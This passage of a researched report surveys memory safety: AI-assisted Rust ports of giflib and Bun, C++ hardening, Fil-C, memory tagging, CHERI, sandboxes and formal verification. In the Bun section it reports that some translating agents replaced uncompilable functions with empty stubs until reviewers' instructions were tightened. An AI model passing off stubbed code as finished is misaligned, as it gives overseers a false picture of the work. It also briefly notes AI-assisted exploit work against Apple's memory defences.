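names.push(String::from("Cy"));
println!("{first}");
```

The first line creates a list that `names` owns, and the second borrows its first entry. The third line adds another name. If the list has run out of room, this moves the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old one. `first` would then point to freed memory, and the last line would print whatever happened to be there. Programmers call this a use-after-free. Attackers value such errors because they can often fill the freed memory with their own data.

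An equivalent C program compiles without errors or warnings. Rust's compiler rejects the third line because `first` is still borrowing from the list. Swapping the last two lines fixes the program because the borrow then ends before the list changes.

The compiler rejects code that it cannot show to be safe, even if the code is correct. It cannot check the code inside a C library, for example, or determine that a certain memory address controls a network card. Unsafe Rust exists for these cases. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer may use raw pointers, which are plain memory addresses with no owner, and is responsible for using them correctly. Good practice is to keep each block short and wrap it in a function that no caller can misuse. Rust's own lists are built this way. According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, most unsafe Rust consists of calls to existing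 code in C, C++ or other languages.

### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

IFP's estimate that a rewrite would remove about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities matches counts from two large software makers. A Microsoft engineer reported in 2019 that roughly 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors. In 2020 the Chromium project found about the same share among 912 serious flaws in its browser. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* quotes the programmer Alex Gaynor, who expects memory errors to make up at least 65 per cent of the vulnerabilities in any C or C++ program with millions of lines.

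These figures describe known flaws in very large programs, and the usual search methods are better at finding memory errors than other kinds. A fuzzer detects crashes, which memory errors often cause. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. As AI models get better at finding logic errors, memory errors will probably make up a smaller share of known flaws, even in programs that nobody rewrites.

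The figure is also a poor measure of harm, because it gives a minor flaw the same weight as one that lets an attacker take over a server. It is best read as the share of known flaws in a big C or C++ program that a perfect translation would have prevented. A real translation also introduces some new mistakes.

### What Android gained from new code

Android provides the best long-term record of how a memory-safe language affects a large system. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time. The number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share fell not only because people found more flaws of other kinds.

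Most of the gain came from writing new code in Rust, Java and Kotlin while engineers gradually fixed the flaws in the old C and C++. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline continues at that rate, ten-year-old code would have 12 to 55 times fewer.

By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, fixed before release. Google's historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. Rust's true advantage is probably smaller, because people have had less time to search its code, which is newer, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

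Starting with new code, as Google did, helps most when a program changes quickly. A small library that its maintainer considers finished gets hardly any new code, so writing that code in a memory-safe language would barely help. The library's existing flaws can only be removed by repairing or translating the old code. Old code also deserves more attention than Google's estimate implies, because AI models now find flaws in it that earlier tools missed.

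### Why C is hard to translate

A C program leaves out much of the information Rust's compiler needs. The programmers may have kept these facts in their heads, written them in a comment or never settled them.

| What C allows | What a translator has to work out |
|---|---|
| A pointer that gives only a memory address | Whether it leads to one item or many, who frees the memory, and when |
| Two pointers to the same memory, both of which can write (aliasing) | Whether they ever overlap, and how to arrange the work so that only one writes at a time |
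| A union, which stores different types of data in the same bytes | Which type is there at each moment, and which other variable keeps track |
| Global variables that any part of the program can change | Who uses them, and whether two threads might do so at once |

The code that determines who owns a piece of memory is often far from the line being translated. A function that receives a pointer may store it in a table, and another function in a different file may free the memory minutes later. To give that memory an owner in Rust, a translator has to trace every path on which the pointer might still be in use. Sometimes no owner fits, because the C program works only by luck or contains a use-after-free, and the translator has to redesign that part of the program.

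### Translation by rule and by language model

C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, replaces each piece of C with equivalent Rust. It is predictable and can handle whole programs, but its output keeps C's raw pointers, so almost all of it is unsafe Rust. Such a translation would have kept FreeBSD's buffer overflow. A programmer would still have to replace the pointers with owned values and references, which is most of the work.

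Unlike fixed rules, a language model can guess from the names, comments and surrounding code that a pointer and a number together describe a list, and replace them with a Rust list that checks each access against its length. But the guess may be wrong, or the model may change what the program does without warning.

In spring 2025, models were still poor at translating C into safe Rust. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reports results on CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects for which people had written safe Rust interfaces and tests. OpenAI's o1 solved 15 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 37 per cent when it could repair its mistakes. Much of the generated code did not compile, often because it broke Rust's rules on how long a value must last or which parts of the program can change it.

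Larson argued for combining the two methods, as TRACTOR does. C2Rust's version behaves like the original and can serve as a baseline for testing a model's more ambitious rewrite. Program analysis provides the model with information about how the code uses each pointer.

In most recent projects, the model writes some Rust, receives the compiler's errors and tries again until the code compiles. Safe Rust code that compiles is free of most memory errors, but it may still do the wrong thing. Tests catch only the changes in behaviour that somebody thought to test for. Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It needs no written tests because the old program supplies the expected answers, which makes it attractive for neglected libraries. Its main limit is that it covers only the inputs tried, whereas a proof of equivalence would cover every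 possible input.

Some of the old program's outputs are also wrong. If the C version writes outside its buffer on some input, the Rust version should behave differently, so someone has to decide which program is wrong each time they differ.

### Google's port of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help rewrite giflib, a widely used C library that reads GIF images. Giflib is the sort of code IFP would start with, and it has only about 3,000 lines.

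*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) describes how the Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Gemini translate the C code into Rust. They kept the library's function names and data layouts so that existing C programs could call the new version without changes. Gemini's first draft saved a lot of work, but people had to correct how it handled the ownership and lifetimes of pointers. The worst trouble was at the boundary where Rust exchanges data with C, where the compiler cannot check what the C code does.

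The engineers then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and required the resulting images to match bit for bit. They also fuzzed the code for six days, through 200 million rounds, while Gemini fixed the differences that came up. The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C: a mishandled rare case in the image decompression code and an out-of-bounds buffer write that an earlier patch had introduced.

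Outside researchers later reported the second fault, now listed as CVE-2026-26740. By then, Google's servers were running the Rust version, which did not have it. The port therefore protected Google before the flaw became public, though Google had found the flaw during the port and could have patched the C version instead.

The new library is about as fast as the old one. Google had run the C version in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain break-ins. It was confident enough in the new version to remove the sandbox, which cut the longest delays. Shorter delays make ports more attractive to companies with a lot of traffic. But removing the sandbox also removes a layer of protection against mistakes in the remaining unsafe code, so a more cautious owner might keep it.

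Google has published the library as giflib-rs so that others can copy the method. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. Few maintainers have 30 million sample files, but they could collect or generate many for common formats such as images, fonts and archives. Network protocols are harder to test this way because the right response depends on earlier messages and timing.

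### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in detail. Sumner has an interest in the port's success, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the port.

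JavaScript frees unused memory automatically and Zig does not, and mixing the two had repeatedly caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. The last Zig version alone fixed several use-after-free errors. Sumner's team already fuzzed Bun around the clock and ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors, but he wanted a compiler that would reject code with such errors before anyone ran it. He estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, so it would never have happened.

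He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory behind every field of every data structure had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. The table gave the translators the lifetime information that Zig, like C, leaves unstated.

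After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers were told to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They wrote the whole program before trying to build it, then used the roughly 16,000 compiler errors as their task list. When functions would not compile, some agents replaced them with empty ones, until Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions.

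The reviewers caught one memory error that Rust's compiler had missed. Bun's Rust code passed a data channel to libuv, a C library, to be closed, and then freed the channel's memory immediately. Libuv closes the channel a moment later, so it would have kept using the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check how long a C library will keep a pointer.

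Bun's test suite did the most to make the port possible. The tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they run unchanged whichever language Bun itself is written in. On Debian, the suite has 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May the port passed the suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no test skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged it into the main version. The computing up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

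The port needed more work after the 11 days before it could be released. On 8 July, Bun 1.4.0, the first Rust version, was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic had been using the port in its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June. In the meantime, the team had done 11 rounds of AI security review and run Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes.

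The preview fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and was 2 to 5 per cent faster in Sumner's tests. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Not all of this came from the language, because the team also tracked down memory leaks with better tools after the port.

The port also broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. Most broke because some code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` check always runs the code inside it. The agents replaced it with `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from the released program along with any code inside it. One such line updated a list of files, so a feature for web developers worked in the version that programmers test but failed in the released one.

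Another regression shows how Rust can limit the harm from a bug. An agent had left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached the new limit, which exposed an old counting mistake that the port had copied from the Zig version. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had its bounds checks turned off and would have written past the end of a block of memory. The Rust version stopped with an error instead, which was still a crash for users but would have been much less useful to an attacker.

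About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, or roughly 3.5 per cent, are inside unsafe blocks. Most of the blocks are a single line that uses a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. That is far less unsafe code than C2Rust would leave, but it is spread over some 13,000 places that someone has to check. The port also did not convert the C++ that makes up about a fifth of Bun's own code, or large outside libraries such as its JavaScript engine. Much of the code that handles hostile input is therefore still memory-unsafe.

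*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's change history, calls the merge "a checkpoint, not a finish line". It counted more than 14,000 unsafe places in the last phase of the work, and 113 Zig files that had no Rust file of the same name. Most of those 113 files probably have Rust counterparts under other names, because they include Bun's web server and the code that locates modules, and the Rust program could not have passed its tests without those parts.

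The same analysis raises a more serious doubt about how well anyone understands the new code. Only 88 of the 6,755 recorded changes came from Sumner's computer, and half of all changes followed the previous one within nine seconds. Sumner read parts of the Zig and Rust side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, but nobody read all million lines that the port added. He replies that the Rust closely follows the old Zig, so anyone who knew the Zig can find their way around the Rust. This is a good argument for a literal translation, but it doesn't apply to a library whose last expert left years ago.

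The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that full rewrites used to be a terrible idea because they took far too long. Bun's rewrite removes much of that objection for projects with excellent tests and an engineer who knows the program well. It is weaker evidence about C, because Bun's Zig code was only five years old and its author was there to explain it.

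Google's agents are rewriting Zircon, the kernel of the Fuchsia operating system, in Rust, according to iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). 新智元's *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026) reports that the port covers 800,000 lines and is already finished. A kernel controls hardware directly and runs many tasks at once, so it needs more unsafe code than most programs and has faults that appear only when tasks happen to run in a particular order. A successful port of Zircon would therefore be better evidence than Bun of whether AI can port old systems software.

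### Flaws that remain in Rust programs

Rewriting software in a memory-safe language can still introduce other kinds of bugs, as happened with Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. In October 2025, Ubuntu replaced its basic command-line utilities, which had been in C for decades, with Rust versions that volunteers had written from scratch. Within weeks, a bug in the new `date` command stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically. The utilities have since received 44 security advisories, reportedly none of them about memory.

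Rust's rules do not cover how a program deals with files and permissions. A utility may check that a file is harmless, but an attacker can swap in another file before the utility opens it. Old C utilities contain many small fixes for cases like this, and programmers who rewrite the utilities from scratch can easily leave them out. A line-by-line translation such as Bun's is more likely to keep them, which is another reason to translate first and tidy up the code later.

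Memory errors still occur in Rust, nearly always through unsafe code. Almost every Rust program uses the standard library, which has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported that its AI scanner had found several memory flaws in the library, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger.

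*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces these bugs to unsafe code that relied on assumptions it should not have. Some of the code relied on a function never panicking, meaning stopping abruptly because of an error. If a panic interrupts a routine while it is moving data, the automatic clean-up may free the same memory twice. Other code relied on the library's users to write their own functions correctly, or on the underlying system to behave as expected. Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping. Because Rust programs normally contain their own copy of the standard library, a fix there protects a program only after its developers rebuild it and users install the new version.

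The Rust compiler has flaws too. In October 2026 somebody reported an 11-year-old bug that makes it accept certain programs written in safe Rust that read freed memory. The Rust project gave the bug high priority but said that only deliberately malicious code would exploit it, according to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026). In December Anthropic's researchers disclosed another, one of several flaws that *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes. They had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust meets its guarantees and looked at where the proof failed. One failure led to a five-line program that reads freed memory, which the compiler had wrongly accepted for more than seven years, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026).

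An ordinary port is unlikely to contain such code by accident. The danger is greater for people who run strangers' Rust code and rely on the compiler alone to contain it, and for projects that accept a contribution designed to look harmless.

Published counts of memory-safety CVEs make Rust look worse than it is. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) warns against comparing the languages' totals, because Rust and C/C++ programmers treat potential memory flaws differently. If a caller could cause a memory error by misusing a safe function in a Rust library, Rust's developers count that as a flaw in the library, even if no real program does it. Almost any C library has functions that a caller can misuse this way, and C programmers normally blame the caller.

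## What can be protected without rewriting it?

Owners of C and C++ programs can make them much harder to exploit without rewriting them. They can recompile the code with extra checks, run it on a processor that detects memory errors, or confine it so that an intruder can do less. Bounds checks in the C++ standard library slow programs the least, by about 0.3 per cent, but miss many memory errors. Methods that catch nearly all of them either make a program much slower or need processors that hardly anyone has yet. The checks also leave mistakes in the code, so an attacker who triggers one can still crash the program, though not take it over.

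### Bounds checks in the C++ library

C++ programmers often keep lists in a `std::vector`, from the language's standard library. If a program tries to read the twelfth entry of a ten-entry vector, an ordinary build reads whatever lies past the end. A hardened version of the library first checks whether the position is within the list, and stops the program if it isn't. Programmers can add this check by recompiling their code, without changing it.

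Google's engineers had expected such checks to slow live services too much, according to Yasuda (2025), in *Safety at Scale*. They tried them in development builds in late 2022, then in a few live services, and by 2024 in nearly all of the company's server software, including Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the results. The average slowdown was 0.30 per cent, partly because the compiler removes checks that it can prove unnecessary. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and fixing them cut one common type of memory crash by 30 per cent. The checks also disrupted a practice attack by the company's red team, the staff who test its defences. In *Poll*, the C++ expert Herb Sutter quotes the engineers' report that only five services opted out entirely.

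Out-of-bounds errors accounted for 40 per cent of the memory-safety exploits that Google saw attackers use over a decade. Yasuda estimates that 75 per cent of the flaws behind zero-day attacks are memory errors. The two figures come from different analyses, but together they suggest that perfect bounds checking would address about 30 per cent of all the flaws behind such attacks. The library's checks address fewer, because C++ code can also use plain pointers, which carry no length to check against. Google has roughly ten million pointer declarations and is converting them to a style that always records the length.

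Use-after-free errors need different checks, which Yasuda says still add several times as much overhead as bounds checks. Google has instead changed its compiler to reject some simple cases before the program runs. This would have prevented about 17 per cent of the use-after-free errors that Google detected in live services.

Apple went further with WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. Its rules ban arithmetic on pointers and unsafe conversions between types, and require every function to hold on to certain shared objects while it uses them. ISO C++'s *Subsetting and restricting C++ for memory safety* reports that each rule covered 90 to 98 per cent of the code within a year, with no measurable slowdown. Programmers had to restructure some of WebKit's approximately 4 million lines. Apple believes the rules would have prevented most past exploits of WebKit.

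Smaller organisations can now get some of this by updating their compilers. The C++ standards committee finished C++26 in March 2026. The new version includes the hardened library and removes the danger of reading a local variable before the program sets its value. But C++ Alliance's *P3874R1*, which summarises a proposal to the committee, describes hardening as "necessary but insufficient" for a memory-safe language, with use-after-free as the main unsolved problem.

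The C++ checks would not have stopped FreeBSD's overflow, because that routine was written in C, which has no equivalent of `std::vector`. Apple uses a compiler option for C that allows indexing into memory only when the memory's size is known. Programmers have to annotate many pointers with the length of the memory they point to, so the option takes more work to adopt than the C++ checks.

### A compiler that checks every access

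Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, makes ordinary C and C++ memory-safe with few or no changes to the source. It gives every pointer a capability, a hidden record of the memory that the pointer may use. The program cannot alter this record, and Fil-C stops the program if it tries to use a pointer to access any other memory. To deal with use-after-free errors, Fil-C adds a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and recycles memory only when no pointer to it remains. This prevents an old pointer from reaching new data stored in the same place.

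Fil-C's guarantee is stricter than Rust's in one respect, because Fil-C has no equivalent of an unsafe block. Programs that already run under it include the standard version of Python, the remote-login program OpenSSH and a complete Linux desktop. Programs run slower under Fil-C, by a factor of about 1.5 in good cases and 4 in bad ones (Chugh, 2026). That could be acceptable for a login server that spends most of its time waiting for the network, but probably not for a busy database.

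Fil-C also has to compile every library in a program, because its output does not link with code from other compilers. The kernel underneath is still ordinary C, so Fil-C would not have helped with the FreeBSD flaw either. But it has an advantage over translation for the neglected libraries that worry Bradley and Sastry, because whoever builds a program can protect the old libraries inside it without waiting for their maintainers and without the tests that a port to Rust would need.

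### Memory tags in processors

Arm, whose processor designs run most phones, has a feature called the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) that catches many memory errors with much less overhead. The processor labels each 16-byte block of memory with one of 16 tags. When a program requests memory, the allocator (the code that hands it out) picks a tag at random and stores a copy in the pointer. At each access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag and reports an error if they differ. This catches an overflow into a neighbouring item, and a use-after-free once the memory has a new tag.

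A wrong pointer has a matching tag by chance one time in 16. If an attacker targeted 1,000 phones with an exploit that needs one lucky match per phone, it would work on about 62 and crash the targeted program on the rest. The crash reports would help the manufacturer find the flaw. This makes tagging a strong defence against spyware, which depends on going unnoticed. It is weaker on a server that restarts after every crash, because the attacker can keep trying and would need 16 attempts on average. An attacker who finds a way to read the tags does not have to guess.

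Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, measured how much memory tagging slows programs on real chips. In the strict mode, which stops a bad memory access before it takes effect, the average slowdown was 2 per cent on Apple's M5 and 3 per cent on AmpereOne, a server processor. On an older set of tests, it was 10 per cent on AmpereOne and 14, 23 and 56 per cent on the three types of core in Google's Pixel 8 phone. One program ran 6.64 times slower on the Pixel's fastest core. The researchers traced the worst cases to particular design choices, and Ampere told them that its next generation fixes one of these. The slowdown therefore seems to depend more on the chip than on tagging itself.

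Google and Apple have used memory tagging very differently. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that uses tagging throughout the system, reports in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that the Pixel 8 had the feature in October 2023, but Android never turned it on by default. The Pixel 11 came out in August 2026 with tagging disabled. Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026) quotes the GrapheneOS developers' suspicion that Google had removed supporting hardware to save money and made tagging too slow. Google enabled it in a December update, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*.

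Apple keeps memory tagging on at all times in the iPhone 17 for the kernel and more than 70 other processes, though apps that users install have to opt in. *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how Apple combined tags with allocators that store different types of data in separate areas. An attacker who reuses freed memory then gets the same type of data as before, which is much less useful. Tags protect the small items within each area. Apple also changed its processors to stop attackers from working out the tags through differences in timing, a weakness that researchers had found in Pixel phones.

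Apple's attack team could not rebuild any of the earlier spyware attacks it tried against Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), even using new flaws. An overflow within a single memory allocation can still succeed because the whole allocation has the same tag, but Apple says such flaws are very rare.

### Can AI get past these defences?

Apple spent five years developing MIE. In May 2026, eight months after Apple announced it, the security company Calif demonstrated an attack that worked despite it on a Mac with an M5 chip. The attack started from an ordinary user's account and ended with full control of the machine. Claude Mythos Preview helped Calif's researchers find two flaws and assisted with the rest of the work. They had a working exploit six days after finding the flaws.

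Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but that getting past MIE took human experts. Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. The attack shows that a small team with a good model can beat one of the best defences of this kind, but not how often such attacks would succeed. The attackers also needed existing access to the Mac, so the attack is not evidence that anyone can break into an iPhone remotely.

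Standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym, and even GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Such defences still make attacks harder for AI systems, but owners should not rely on them instead of patching known flaws.

### CHERI processors

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and its partners, removes the element of chance in tagging. A CHERI pointer is twice the normal size and includes the limits of the memory it may use, which the processor checks at each access. The processor also keeps a hidden mark showing that the pointer is genuine and clears it if a program tampers with the pointer, so an attacker cannot make a valid pointer out of ordinary data. If FreeBSD had compiled its routine for such a processor, the overlong packet would have triggered an error at the end of the buffer.

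*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that most C and C++ needs little or no change beyond recompiling. CHERI can also divide one program into compartments that cannot reach each other's memory. Protection against use-after-free errors takes extra work and time. Researchers have moved FreeBSD and the database PostgreSQL to CHERI, according to *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026). *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), however, describes problems with database code that packs pointers tightly, changes their individual bits or divides up a large block of memory itself. To work with Arm's tags, the same code needed changes only to its allocators.

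No reliable general figure exists for how much CHERI slows programs down. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say that its effect on performance "remains understudied", and have built a simulator to help measure it. The larger obstacle is that few people can buy a CHERI processor. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip with a version of CHERI for small devices. This version protects against use-after-free errors. The announcement's author co-founded the company that makes the chip. Such chips could protect the firmware of future pumps, meters and sensors, but not the billions of devices already in service.

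### Sandboxes, and the Wasmtime flaws

A sandbox limits which files, memory and network connections a program can use. It works whatever language the program is written in, and it contains the damage from logic errors as well as memory errors. Firefox's isolated processes are one example. Operators of industrial equipment apply the same idea to whole networks. Buterin would sandbox most software outside a small core that engineers have proved correct.

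Sandboxes slow a program down whenever data crosses their boundary, which is why Google was glad to remove the one around giflib. They also protect only what is outside them, so an intruder who takes over a sandboxed image reader can still see or falsify every image that passes through it.

WebAssembly is a popular way to build sandboxes. Compilers can turn code written in C, C++ and other languages into WebAssembly modules, which a program called a runtime executes. A module may use only its own memory and the functions the runtime gives it. In October 2026 the maintainers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, disclosed two flaws that could let a malicious module escape its sandbox. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the maintainers rated both flaws 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

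Both flaws were in Cranelift, the part of Wasmtime that turns modules into machine code. Cranelift is written in Rust, but Rust's compiler cannot check the machine code that Cranelift produces. One flaw affected every type of processor, and the other affected only 64-bit Arm chips. The maintainers had already fixed another escape on those chips in April. Companies that run their customers' code were most at risk, since an attacker had to supply the module. The maintainers released fixes on 19 and 20 October and knew of no attacks. Versions they no longer supported got no fix, including one whose support had ended only two months earlier.

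A sandbox is part of the trusted computing base of everything that relies on it, so a single mistake in its runtime can expose all its users at once. It still reduces the amount of code that has to be correct, because defenders can concentrate on one runtime instead of every program inside it.

### How the measures compare with rewriting

| Measure | What the owner must do | What it stops | Slowdown |
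|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | Recompile and fix the bugs that appear | Out-of-bounds access through library structures | About 0.3% |
| Fil-C | Recompile the program and all its libraries | All memory errors in the compiled code | 1.5 to 4 times slower |
| Memory tagging | Buy new hardware and adapt the allocator | Most overflows and use-after-free errors, by chance | 2–3% on the best chips, far more on some |
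| CHERI | Buy new hardware, recompile and adapt some code | Out-of-bounds access; use-after-free with extra work | Not well measured |
| Sandbox | Decide what the program may reach | Damage outside the sandbox, from any flaw | Depends on how much data crosses the boundary |
| Rewrite in Rust | Translate and test the code | Nearly all memory errors outside unsafe code | None in the giflib and Bun ports |

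Recompiling is by far the fastest way to cover a lot of code. Google hardened hundreds of millions of lines in about two years, while the Great Refactor allows about five years for 100 million. Google did not have to understand or retest each program, as translating it would require, but it did have to fix the bugs the checks exposed. An owner who plans to rewrite a C++ program can therefore get some protection in the meantime by turning on the library checks.

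For programs that have to be fast, rewriting in Rust gives stronger protection because the compiler prevents use-after-free errors before the program runs. But most large Rust programs, including Bun, still depend on some C or C++, and memory tagging or a sandbox can protect those parts. An owner who can neither recompile the software nor replace the machine can only confine it from outside, usually by restricting what can reach it over the network.

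## What can formal verification prove, and how far can it spread?

Formal verification can prove that a program obeys a written rule on every possible input. Hardened libraries and sandboxes make a faulty program harder to exploit, whereas a proof shows that a particular kind of fault is absent. In the best-known project, a year of expert work covered only a few hundred lines of code. AI models now write many of the proofs, so the hardest remaining work is deciding what to prove and ensuring that the proof covers the code people actually run. Perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of critical memory-unsafe code has a purpose precise enough for a full proof of correctness. Narrower guarantees, such as proof that a program never crashes on bad input, could spread much further.

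### A transfer that cannot create money

Suppose a bank wants to be certain that moving money between two accounts never creates any. These lines are in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs:

```lean
def transfer (a b amt : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  if amt ≤ a then (a - amt, b + amt) else (a, b)

theorem no_new_money (a b amt : Nat) :
    (transfer a b amt).1 + (transfer a b amt).2 = a + b := by
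  by_cases h : amt ≤ a
  · simp only [transfer, if_pos h]; omega
  · simp only [transfer, if_neg h]
```

The first two lines are the implementation, the program itself. It takes the payer's balance `a`, the payee's balance `b` and an amount, all non-negative whole numbers, and returns the two new balances. If the payer can't afford the payment, the balances stay the same. The next two lines are the specification, which requires the new balances to add up to the old total for any three such numbers.

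The last three lines are the proof, which covers two cases. If the payer has enough money, the new total is (a − amt) + (b + amt), and `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, confirms that this equals a + b. If the payer has too little, the balances don't change, so neither does their total. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every step.

Now suppose the programmer forgets to check that the payer can afford the payment. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so if a payer with 3 coins sends 5 to an empty account, the payer ends up with 0 and the payee with 5. The total has risen from 3 coins to 5. No valid proof exists that this program preserves the total, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A tester would have noticed the mistake only by trying an overdrawn payment.

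However, the theorem is narrower than it looks. It has no rule about who may order a transfer, so a program that let a thief empty any account would satisfy it. It also treats the two balances as separate. If a customer with 10 coins pays herself 5, and the surrounding code stores both results in her one account, the second result overwrites the first and she has 15. Lean's whole numbers also have no upper limit, while a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the proof would not cover a balance that overflowed.

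### Four early successes

The most famous verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the smallest possible core of an operating system. It controls memory and decides which programs may communicate, while device drivers and file systems run as separate programs. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. By 2009 the group had proved that 7,500 of the C lines match their specification. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line verified.

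The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of them went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into tools and reusable libraries. That is 300 verified lines per person-year, or 625 if the tools and libraries already exist. The work never quite ends because the proofs have to change whenever the code does, as Andronick (2022) explains in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of a proved property since 2009.

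An attacker could still look for mistakes in the 1,200 lines of C start-up code and 600 lines of assembly that the original seL4 proof left out, or exploit a processor fault. The easiest target is probably a badly written program running on the kernel, since seL4 lets that program do whatever its owner has permitted.

DARPA tried the seL4 kernel on a real aircraft in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt software for Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 to keep the parts separate. Professional hackers then received control of one non-critical part of the onboard computer and tried to reach the rest, but they could not disrupt the flight. This was only one team's test, and most of the helicopter's software was unverified, so the result does not prove the helicopter secure. But it is good evidence that a small verified kernel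 can contain a large unverified program, which takes less work than verifying the whole program.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its output behaves like the original program. This matters for security because a faulty compiler can introduce a vulnerability when it compiles correct source code. Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors. In their 2011 results, quoted on seL4's website, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they couldn't find wrong output, despite about six years of processor time. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's.

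The researchers did find bugs outside the proved part. Vitalik Buterin describes one in his May 2026 essay "A shallow dive into formal verification", which the news site ChainCatcher republished as *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026). CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too big for its 16-bit slot. The developers' model of the processor omitted this limit because they assumed a later tool would catch the error.

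Verified code has also reached ordinary users through browsers. Firefox has used verified encryption routines since 2017, and Chrome's encryption library includes arithmetic code that a tool generated along with a proof that it is correct. But an attacker can ignore these routines and look for flaws in the millions of lines of unverified code around them.

### Apple's encryption library

Apple's corecrypto library handles encryption on more than 2.5 billion devices. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages.

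A specification can be much simpler than the code that implements it. Apple's C code for adding two polynomials loops through an array of 16-bit numbers, while the specification is a single line about adding matching entries. The difference is far greater for a complete algorithm, so Apple's engineers connected the code to the specification in stages. They rewrote the C by hand as a model in the Cryptol language and used a tool to verify that the model matched the code. A second tool translated the model for Isabelle, the proof checker also used for seL4. The engineers had already written the published standards in Isabelle's language, and more than 50,000 proof steps connected the translated model to those standards. Apple had also written some routines in assembly for speed, and it proved each one equivalent to the C routine it replaced.

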